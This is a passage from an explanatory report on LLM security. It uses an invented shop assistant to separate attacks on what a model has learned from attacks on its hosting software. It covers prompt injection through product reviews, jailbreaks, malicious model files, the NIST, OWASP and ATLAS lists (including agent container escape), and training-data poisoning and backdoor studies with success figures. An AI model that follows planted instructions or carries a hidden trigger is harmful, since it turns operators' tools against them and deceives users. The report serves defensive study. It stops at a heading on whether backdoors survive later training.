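# The attack surface of language models and where ordinary software security begins

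## What a language model system consists of and what an attack surface is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Its weights, the numbers that determine the result, come from training on a very large body of text. Companies use these models in chat windows, search pages and coding tools, and often connect them to other programs, so that the text a model produces can make those programs look up a record or move money.

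Some attacks on these systems target what the model has learned. The attacker plants material in its training data, feeds it misleading text, extracts secrets from its answers or gets past its guardrails, meaning anything intended to stop it giving harmful output. Other attacks target the ordinary software around the model, which has bugs and careless settings like any other software. The two kinds of attack need different repairs, which different people can make. Attacks that a model carries out on other systems, for instance by writing malware, are a separate question. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) leave them out of *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, arguing that the model mostly speeds up development in such attacks, much as it does in harmless use.

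### A shop's support assistant

The example from here on is an invented online shop whose engineers wanted an assistant to answer customers' questions. They downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case several years of support tickets. They run it on an open-source inference server, a program that loads the weights and runs the model on each request. A filter checks the assistant's replies before customers see them. The assistant can read product reviews and issue refunds.

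Let D stand for all the training data, the developer's huge collection of text as well as the shop's tickets. Training turns D into the weights θ:

θ = Train(D)

"Train" covers a good deal here, including the learning algorithm, its settings and the order of the stages. Running the trained model on an input x, which engineers call inference, gives an output y:

y = f(x; θ)

The input x changes with every request, while the parameters θ stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The function f is fairly short, generic code that mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the same f with a different θ gives a different assistant. f usually picks among the likely next words partly at random, so the same x can give a different output y.

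Suppose a customer writes that her kettle leaks, that other buyers seem to have the same trouble, and that she wants her money back. The shop's web interface checks that she has logged in and passes her message to a program that assembles x. This program puts the shop's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a description of the two tools before her message, forming one long string of text. The inference server runs f on this string, and the first y is a line of structured text that names the review tool and the kettle's product number. Ordinary code recognises the format, fetches the reviews and appends them to x. The second run produces a call to the refund tool, also ordinary code, which contacts the payment system. The third run produces a reply to the customer, which passes through the filter before it reaches her screen. A model connected to tools in this way is called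 an agent.

The guardrails are in the model's weights and in separate programs called filters. The developer trained the model on examples of declining harmful requests, so those trained refusals are part of θ, not the server's code. An input filter inspects x before the model runs, and an output filter inspects y afterwards. The shop has only an output filter, which reads replies to customers but not tool calls. A filter may be a plain list of words or a second trained model with its own weights. The rest of the system is hosting software: the code that loads the model file, the inference server, the web interface, and the operating system.

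Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that with generative models different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. In the shop's case, one company trained the model, volunteers maintain the server, the shop supplied the tickets and strangers write the reviews. Debar and colleagues separate attacks at inference, whose effects last for a session, from attacks at training, whose effects are permanent. But if the shop retrains its assistant on recent conversations, what a customer types is part of x today and part of D next month, so its effect can outlast the session.

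### Vulnerabilities, exploits and threat models

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not want. An exploit is whatever uses the weakness, such as an input, a file or a series of requests. If the refund tool never checked whether an order belonged to the customer asking, that omission would be the vulnerability, and a refund request with another customer's order number would be the exploit. How much the omission matters depends on who can send such a request. Security analysts therefore write down a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want.

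For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities an attacker may have. The simplest is query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs, which every customer of the shop has. Anyone who can post a review has resource control, because the model will read what they wrote. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, put such "malicious content providers" in a separate class and note that they need not be users of the system. People who wrote to customer support three years ago had a little training data control, most of them without knowing it. Model control, the ability to change θ, is harder to gain over the shop's copy, although anyone can download the original open weights and change those.

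Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can do little more than query it, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. The shop's attackers are gray-box because it chose a model with open weights. They can study the original model for as long as they like, but they don't have the tickets or the fine-tuned weights.

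### The three security properties

To say what an attack has damaged, security specialists use three properties. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, define confidentiality as the protection of data against unauthorised access, integrity as the guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering, and availability as the guarantee that people can always use services and data as intended. An attacker can break each of them through the shop's software or through what the model has learned:

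| Property | Through the hosting software | Through the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A wrong setting lets strangers download the ticket archive | The assistant repeats a customer's address from a ticket in D |
| Integrity | An intruder edits the refund records | Text in a review leads the model to output a refund that no customer requested |
| Availability | A flood of connections brings down the web interface | Some inputs make the model produce endless output and tie up the server |

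The property alone does not determine what kind of attack took place. Terminology also differs slightly between fields. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who attack machine learning tend to say "privacy" where security people say "confidentiality", and use it even for theft of the weights. The meaning of "availability" differs more. Berghoff and colleagues point out that many attacks described as availability attacks make a system's outputs wrong on a large scale. For example, a spam filter that blocks legitimate mail is still running but useless.

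One kind of harm fits the three properties badly. Suppose a customer talks the assistant into explaining how to make a poison. No data leaked, no record changed and the service stayed up. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal for such cases, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead classify it under integrity, as a breach of "policy integrity". Both classifications are workable, but a separate category seems more useful because the attacker here is a user who got what they asked for, and the victim may be someone who has never heard of the shop, whereas the victims in the table above are the shop or its customers.

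### The attack surface in software security

The idea of an attack surface began with attempts to compare versions of Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack, where earlier measures had counted bugs in the code or published reports of vulnerabilities. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, then gave the idea a formal definition. In their account a system's attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

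- M is the set of entry points and exit points. An entry point is a method, that is, a callable piece of the program, that receives data from outside, whether directly or by way of another method. An exit point sends data out.
- C is the set of channels, the means by which anyone connects to the system, such as a network socket.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that an attacker can also get at, and that the system reads or writes directly.

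Counting the members of these sets would mislead, because some members matter far more than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each member a ratio of damage potential to effort. A method's damage potential depends on its privileges, so one that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one without them. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. Adding up the ratios within each set gives three numbers that an analyst can use to compare similar systems, as Manadhata and colleagues did with two mail servers and two file-transfer programs.

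A high score means that an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit whatever vulnerabilities the code has, and will do more damage with them. The code may still have few vulnerabilities. The measure leaves out side channels, where an attacker learns something from clues such as the time a computation takes.

NIST's glossary of security terms defines *attack surface* more loosely, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. These points need not be methods in code. This broader sense suits a language model better, since its attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out of it or change it.

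Much of the shop's attack surface is still easy to list in the old terms. M includes the functions that receive customers' messages, fetch reviews and contact the payment system. C includes the public website and the inference server's own network ports. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) recounts that an inference server without a login lets outsiders run up computing bills, copy the models or tamper with them. I includes the reviews, the configuration files and, if an attacker can get at it, the model file. An assessor could list all of this correctly without knowing that the program in the middle is a language model, but the list would miss much of the danger.

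### Learned and programmed behaviour

If the shop had programmed its refund policy to pay when an order is less than thirty days old and costs less than fifty euros, a developer could point to the line of code, and no product review could affect it. In the assistant, whatever inclines the model to propose a refund is spread across θ. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, describe this as a change from logic that a developer writes to logic that an algorithm infers from data. Developers then affect the rules only indirectly, by changing what training derives them from. Berghoff and colleagues add that even when a trained system performs well, people usually cannot tell why it gives its answers. So when the model makes a bad refund decision, there is no faulty line for an engineer to correct. The shop can alter D and train again, or put ordinary code around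 the model, such as a cap on refunds.

Learned behaviour also makes the classical measure's way of weighing data unreliable. Manadhata and colleagues assume that a data item's type limits the harm it can do. A file can contain executable code, for example, but an entry in the Windows registry, a store of settings, cannot. A product review is plain text, so it should score low. But an LLM receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities of LLM applications to this. They compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and values separately. The shop's x, however, is a single string, so the model may follow a sentence in a review as an instruction, and the review could then do any harm that the tools make possible.

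This is also why adding tools enlarges the attack surface so quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the growth as the product of the additions rather than their sum. A simple count supports this. If a model reads from m untrusted sources and can trigger n actions, there are m × n routes from a source to an action, because x connects every source to every action. For example, a shop's assistant can read reviews harmlessly if it can only talk, and letting it issue refunds creates a risk that involves only customers if it reads nothing but their messages. If it does both, a stranger who posts a review has a route to the shop's money. The count covers all routes that exist, and experiments are needed to find out how many an attacker can really use. An older security term for an assistant in this position is a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into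 using its authority by an outsider who lacks that authority.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines that run on large models, uses "attack surface" only for the earliest boundary at which an attacker can act directly on the system. It calls the parts affected later the "effect surface". In the shop, the review form would be the attack surface and the refund tool the effect surface. This definition of attack surface is narrower than NIST's, but the distinction is useful because without it an investigator may blame the refund tool for missing money even though the tool worked as coded.

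The classical triple also leaves out what happened before deployment, because it describes a running program and the surroundings with which that program exchanges data. Applied strictly, it would exclude D, since the running assistant never reads the old tickets, which may be on another machine or no longer exist. But anyone who influenced the tickets also influenced θ. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that a model partly memorises its training data, so an attacker who studies its behaviour can also learn about a dataset that was never deployed. An assessor therefore has to treat the training process as a separate system, with entry points that may have been open years before the assistant was deployed.

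Howard and colleagues counted opportunities for attack, though they could have counted bugs, since bugs in ordinary code can be found, listed and fixed. Nobody can yet read through θ and list the inputs that will make a model misbehave. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check its output before anything executes it, as they would with code from an untrusted source. On that assumption, the shop's engineers learn more from asking who can get text into x or D, and what actions y can trigger, than from asking how well the model behaved in last week's tests.

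## How to tell an attack on the model from an attack on its software

Researchers began sorting attacks on learning systems well before language models, when the systems worth attacking were spam filters and intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took an intrusion detector as their example. It learns from past traffic a function f that labels each new event "normal" or "intrusion", and the attacker wants a harmful event to get the label "normal". They describe an attack on such a learner by three features:

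- Influence. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by other means, such as probing the finished learner or analysing it offline.
- Specificity. This is a scale. At one end the attacker cares about a single event or a few, and at the other any mistake will do.
- Security violation. In an integrity attack, intrusions pass as normal. In an availability attack, the detector makes so many errors of both kinds that nobody can use it.

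An attacker who feeds the detector misleading traffic until it ignores one chosen exploit has made a targeted causative integrity attack. If they instead try variants of the exploit until one gets through, the attack is exploratory, because f does not change. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a later version of this scheme that adds privacy violations, in which the attacker obtains confidential information from the classifier.

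The influence feature applies fairly well to the shop's assistant. Planting a support ticket to change how the assistant behaves is data poisoning, a causative attack. Jailbreaks and prompt injections count as exploratory. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its guardrails should prevent. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The feature still separates attacks that change θ from those that don't, although "exploratory" is an odd word for a product review that triggers a refund, since the attacker isn't finding anything out.

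That question is safer than asking when the attack took place. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) applies the old division to language models but uses "causative" for anything that happens during training. It therefore includes gradient leakage, in which an eavesdropper reconstructs training data from the updates computed in training and need not alter what the model learns. It also counts tampering with worked examples in a prompt as a training attack, although those examples are part of x and θ stays the same. The slip is understandable, because a language model can pick up a task from examples in its input, so an attacker can change what it has "learned" for one request.

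Barreno and colleagues separate the model from its software by calling something an "attack" only if it targets a learning system and an "intrusion" if it targets a computer system. By these definitions, breaking into the shop's server and editing θ on the disk is an intrusion, even though it changes the assistant's behaviour more thoroughly than most poisoners could. Attacks and intrusions also tend to occur together. An attacker misleads the detector so that an intrusion can follow, or breaks in first to corrupt the learner.

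### Conventional and AI-based vulnerabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel divided vulnerabilities into conventional and AI-based ones. Conventional vulnerabilities come with the hardware and software needed to build, run and interact with an AI system. AI-based vulnerabilities let an adversary manipulate the AI to compromise a product or its users' data, or steal the AI or its training data.

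One of the two definitions classifies attacks by where the weakness is, and the other by what the attacker does. Model theft falls under both. An intruder who copies the weights from a badly configured server steals the model through a conventional security weakness. A customer can also steal something close to the model, even when every setting is correct, by asking it many thousands of questions and training an imitation on the answers.

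Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect such overlaps. In one of their examples, an attacker uses a conventional code injection flaw to alter what a model reads, which allows a prompt injection that affects other users. They therefore assess every vulnerability, whatever its kind, by which part of the AI system it lets the attacker reach and how much control it gives there. For example, someone who can rewrite a tool's description can add to x but cannot read or replace the whole of it. In the shop, that person would have much the same power as someone who posts a review, although they would probably have got it by breaking into a server.

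### Four tests

An assessor classifying a particular attack needs something closer to a procedure. The four questions below draw on ideas common in the literature, but the wording is this report's own.

- Mechanism: did all the code run as specified? If every program did what its designers meant it to do and harm followed anyway, the cause probably lies in what the model learned.
- Substitution: would the attack survive if another model were put in? If the shop changes θ, leaves the code alone and the attack still works, the software is the likelier culprit.
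- Remedy: does a code patch remove the weakness, or does it take retraining or redesign?
- Outcome: did the attack violate confidentiality, integrity or availability?

The remedy test depends on what "remove" means. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. A cap on refunds is a few lines of code, but it is only a mitigation because the model is still just as easy to mislead.

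Four cases show how the tests work, and they often disagree:

| Case | Mechanism: did all the code run as specified? | Substitution: would the attack survive another model? | Remedy: does a code patch remove the weakness? | Outcome: which property did it violate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields toxic text | Yes | Sometimes | No, it takes retraining | None of the three |
| A model file runs code when it loads | Often yes | Yes | Yes | Potentially all three |
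| A user recovers memorised personal data | Yes | Only if the new model learned from the same data | No, it takes retraining | Confidentiality |
| A product review hides an instruction | Yes | Often | No, it takes redesign | Integrity |

Suppose a customer talks the assistant into writing a page of racist abuse. The web interface and the inference server worked properly. The output filter did too, if it only checks for listed words and the abuse contained none of them. If a bug made the filter skip long replies, it would be partly at fault. Another model might or might not refuse the same request. These facts suggest an attack on the model, and retraining is the way to change how it responds. But by the outcome test, this may not be a security problem at all, unless misuse is counted as a fourth kind of violation, as Vassilev and colleagues do.

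The mechanism test misleads when a model file contains an attacker's commands. The shop downloads a file that holds good weights and a stranger's commands, and the loader runs the commands. Some file formats allow this by design, because the loader rebuilds the stored objects by following instructions in the file. All the code ran as specified, which seems to put the blame on the model, but the commands run before the model has processed a single word. The flaw is in the specification, and the mechanism test can't reveal it because it only checks whether the code followed the specification. Substitution correctly places the weakness in the software, provided that the assessor replaces only the weights and leaves the commands in the file, since the attack then works as well as before. (Replacing the whole file would stop the attack, but only because it also removes the commands.) A loader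 that accepts only numbers removes the weakness.

With memorised data, it is unclear what counts as "another model". Suppose a customer gets the assistant to repeat somebody else's address from an old support ticket. If the shop swaps in an untouched open-weight model that never saw the tickets, the attack fails. If it fine-tunes the new model on the same tickets, as it almost certainly would, the address may well come out again. In the notation θ = Train(D), the problem is in D and carries over to every θ trained on it. The fix is to remove the addresses from the tickets and retrain. A filter that blocks the exact address is only a fairly weak mitigation. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a threat analysis for the security company NCC Group, points out that an attacker may persuade a model to give a censored secret in an encoded form the filter does not recognise.

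This leak exposed customers' addresses, the same outcome as if a stranger had downloaded the ticket archive because of a wrong setting. But to prevent a repeat, an engineer would have to do something completely different in each case.

The substitution test can give the wrong answer when the attack is a hidden instruction. A review contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model outputs a refund call, and the refund tool pays. A different language model might well do the same, although the wording might need changing, because it too would receive its instructions and the review in a single string, a weakness that nccdavid attributes to current model architectures in general. Taken literally, the test would then classify this as an attack on the software. That can't be right, because no line of the shop's code treated the review as a command.

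A stricter version of the test avoids this. The engineers replace the model with a stub instead of another language model. The stub is a few lines of code that return the same harmless reply whatever x contains. A review can't make it issue a refund, a jailbreak can't make it abusive, and it has no memorized data to leak. The commands in the booby-trapped file would still run on loading, and strangers could still download the ticket archive. This version is also the easiest to carry out, because it requires a test copy of the system but no agreement about what anybody specified.

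As a remedy, nccdavid recommends denying the model access to anything an attacker should not have. The shop could remove the refund tool from any run that has read a review, or have an employee approve refunds in those runs. Both changes are ordinary code and leave θ alone, but they change what the assistant can do for customers, so they are more a redesign than a patch. The shop can redesign its own assistant right away, whereas retraining the underlying model to treat instructions differently is mostly up to the company that trained it.

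When an attack has several steps, each step has to be judged separately as an attack on the model or on its software. nccdavid gives the example of an attacker who changes how a model behaves by adding samples to training data in an insecure storage bucket (a folder on a cloud service). The open bucket is a configuration error that the owner can correct in a minute. Any changes the samples have already made to θ remain until somebody retrains the model on clean data.

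### Whether AI vulnerabilities are a kind of their own

Unlike the other three tests, the outcome test does not depend on cause, and some people think it is the only one that matters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes the disagreement. On one view, AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules inferred from data and abilities to generate content that traditional threat models never covered. On the other, prompt injection is not special, because a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or by prompt injection.

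The best argument for looking only at outcomes comes from the history of security itself. Spring and colleagues use a definition on which a vulnerability is any set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, explicit or implicit. The cause may be a defect in the code, a configuration or design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in their surroundings. They then distinguish four levels at which a weakness can sit:

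- configuration, as when an administrator leaves a system folder open for anyone to write to;
- implementation, a mistake in a particular program, which is what most people mean by a vulnerability;
- protocol, a flaw in an agreed way of exchanging data, which every program that follows the protocol inherits;
- algorithm, a flaw in the underlying method, such as the one in MD5.

MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and cryptographers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Even programs that implemented MD5 perfectly had this weakness, so fixing a bug in any of them would not have helped. MD5's weakness therefore passes the mechanism test, yet it still belongs to ordinary security. Passing the test hardly proves, then, that prompt injection is something new. A language model's tendency to follow planted instructions looks like an algorithm-level flaw that every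 product built on the model inherits.

People who think AI vulnerabilities are different can fairly reply that MD5 had replacements. Engineers could switch to a stronger fingerprint function, and the known attack stopped working. No developer has yet shown a general-purpose language model that reliably ignores planted instructions, so there is no equivalent replacement. It was also clear how MD5 had failed, because two different files should not have had the same fingerprint. There is no comparably clear rule for which of the endless possible inputs a model should refuse. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

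Piao and colleagues are not entirely persuaded, noting that research has found modern computers, too, to be too complex to secure completely, and that software companies have long shipped products first and secured them later. Perfect security therefore never distinguished ordinary software from language models. But a patched bug in ordinary code normally stays fixed, while a jailbreak blocked by retraining may work again when reworded.

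They also read the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, and some of what they found supports the outcome view. Vendors accepted flaws described by the security goal they violate, such as unauthorised access to data, in 29 of 32 mentions, but accepted jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. They accepted model extraction, the copying of a model through its outputs, in 9 of 10 mentions and prompt injection in 10 of 14, so a dislike of machine-learning vocabulary does not explain the low figure for jailbreaks. Vendors seem instead to accept a flaw when somebody stands to lose data, money or intellectual property. The counts are small, however, and a vendor may also exclude jailbreaks because it cannot repair them, which is the other side's point.

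Jailbreaks are hard to classify under the outcome view. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, whose makers aren't expected to stop them from correcting the grammar of abusive letters. On this reasoning, toxic output fails to meet new and higher expectations but has little to do with security. Someone else could reply that the shop plainly has at least an implicit policy against racist replies, and that the jailbreak violated it. Both readings fit the definition that Spring and colleagues use. But if the owner's wishes determine the policy, almost any unwelcome output becomes a vulnerability, and the outcome test no longer excludes much.

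In the other three cases, the dispute is mostly about the purpose of the classification. The shop's manager, deciding how urgently to respond to a leaked address, can ignore how it leaked. The urgency depends on who was harmed and how badly, which the outcome test determines. The engineer needs to know whether to change a setting or a training set. Treating AI vulnerabilities as a separate category is justified for the engineer's purpose, but it should not affect how urgently the manager responds.

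### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS cover

Few assessors start from general tests. Most work through a published list, and the three best-known lists draw their boundaries differently. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines its field by mechanism, as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. NIST dates the current edition to March 2025. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. On a strict reading, it also excludes a booby-trapped model file, because that attack doesn't exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

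In the index of attacks on generative models, however, four of the five headings name the result of an attack (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse), and the fifth, "supply chain", names a route. Prompt injection can produce all four results, so it appears under each of those headings. The only entry under "supply chain" is model poisoning. The entry "compromising connected resources", filed under privacy, involves software because what an attacker can reach depends on the access that engineers gave the model. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

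OWASP, a community best known for its list of the ten main risks in web applications, publishes a similar list for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition in September and reported that its compilers had drawn on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. prompt injection
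2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

The OWASP list covers anything that could harm whoever runs the application. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker, so that entry would fall outside NIST's scope. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more access or freedom to act than it should, results from a decision by the engineers. A high rank also does not mean many incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite low incident counts, which the list's compilers attribute to a "defense effect". That may be the reason, but counts would also be low if victims often failed to notice the attack.

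The clearest software flaw on the list is improper output handling, where an application passes the model's output to another program without checking it. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* likens it to cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which a page includes an attacker's text and a visitor's browser runs it as code. If the shop's website passed the assistant's replies to the browser unchecked, a test with a stub that returns only harmless text would miss the flaw, but a stub that returns the attacker's text would reveal it. A patch to the website would fix it.

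The same hostile stub could also order a refund, and the refund tool would pay it. A website never has a good reason to run a customer-service reply as code, so a patch can forbid that outright. But the shop sometimes wants the refund tool to act on the model's output, and no simple rule in the code can distinguish a deserved refund from one ordered because of instructions in a review.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, has the widest scope of the three. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against systems that include AI, together with mitigations. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE,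 *Updates*, 2025). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases with many additions on agents, so an assessor should check the date of any copy. ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence for them, using "feasible" for those that have worked only in research, and users can filter by grade.

ATLAS covers attacks from the first preparations to the final damage, and it includes ordinary exploits because real attackers use whatever works. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial summary that warns readers to verify its version numbers, lists "Escape to Host" among the techniques added in February 2026. The attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of a container, the compartment in which the operating system confines a program, and reach the machine underneath. A misled model may have started the attack, but any vulnerability in the container is in ordinary code and would still be there if a stub replaced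 the model. An assessor who finds an incident in ATLAS knows that it matters to AI systems, but still has to work out which of its steps a patch would stop.

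## Attacks through the training data

An attacker who poisons the training data D needs no access to the shop's server or the running assistant. They add or change text in D, and ordinary training then produces the behaviour they want.

Models learn in stages, and different people can write to the data for each stage. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer usually trains it on requests paired with good answers. Many developers also collect preference data by having people pick the better of two answers. They use this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

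| Stage | Who can write to the data | For the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone who can put text on a page that a web crawler visits | Strangers, long before the shop chose the model |
| Fine-tuning | The developer's staff and contractors, and people whose messages the developer collects | The developer's contractors, then the shop's customers and support staff |
| Preference data | People paid to compare answers, and users whose ratings the developer collects | The developer's raters, since the shop collects no comparisons |

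Poisoned preference data affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a few false comparisons can teach the reward model to misjudge any answer that involves a phrase the attacker chose. The language model then acquires the same flaw as it learns to score well with the reward model.

### From a web comment to a changed model

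Text on the web reaches a model only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a web page would pass both steps. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open training sets. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced the comments in the archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the published filters of one such training set, Dolma 3.

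They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The program that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This figure may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show, and other developers filter differently. Graf and colleagues found that text in automatically placed advertisements almost never gets into training data, since the usual crawlers save a page before its advertisements load. An attacker can also take over a web address that a dataset points to. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false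 claims.

Once a document d is in the corpus, training treats it like any other. The training program measures the model's prediction error L on the document and moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; d)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages over many documents. If d contains an odd phrase followed by gibberish, the step makes gibberish slightly more likely after that phrase. Clean documents rarely contain the phrase, so training on them probably does little to undo the change.

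The result is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in this case the odd phrase. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch language in response to a trigger planted in pre-training. They compared the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists. The backdoor therefore partly reuses components that the model needs for ordinary work, so an engineer can't simply remove it as a separate part.

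Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse at everything, which they can do by attaching wrong labels to training examples. Any decent test will show that something is wrong. Others want a targeted bias, such as a preference for one brand, which affects everyone who asks about the subject. A backdoor is harder to notice than either because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model.

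Graf and colleagues also measured bias by training small models on text in which 0.1% of tokens came from comments favouring one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without the poison. Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of this bias, reducing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%.

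### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest poisoning experiment published up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and ran each combination three times.

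A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

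With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of each corpus is easy to work out:

- Poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- Share for the 13-billion model: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%
- Share for the 600-million model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

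The poison's share was about 22 times smaller in the largest model's corpus than in the smallest's, yet the backdoor worked in both.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length, and a corpus ten times larger would require ten times as many. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, adding clean text does not dilute the attack, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more pages to write on. Filtering also becomes harder, because a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents only raises the number an attacker must submit from 250 to 25,000.

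Anthropic argues in its account of the study that the result helps attackers less than one might expect, because their main difficulty was always getting text into the corpus, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus must try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they skip pages without comments. Automated commenting makes this feasible. But the planted comments were far shorter than the documents in the 2025 experiment, averaging fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them may not be enough.

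Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It did so for over 80% of triggered questions once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

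The rule does not seem to hold for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a liking for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, that the data never openly mentioned. In this case the share of poisoned examples mattered, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The difference may arise because clean examples rarely counteract a backdoor, since they lack its trigger, whereas all of them counteract a general bias.

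### Whether a backdoor survives later training

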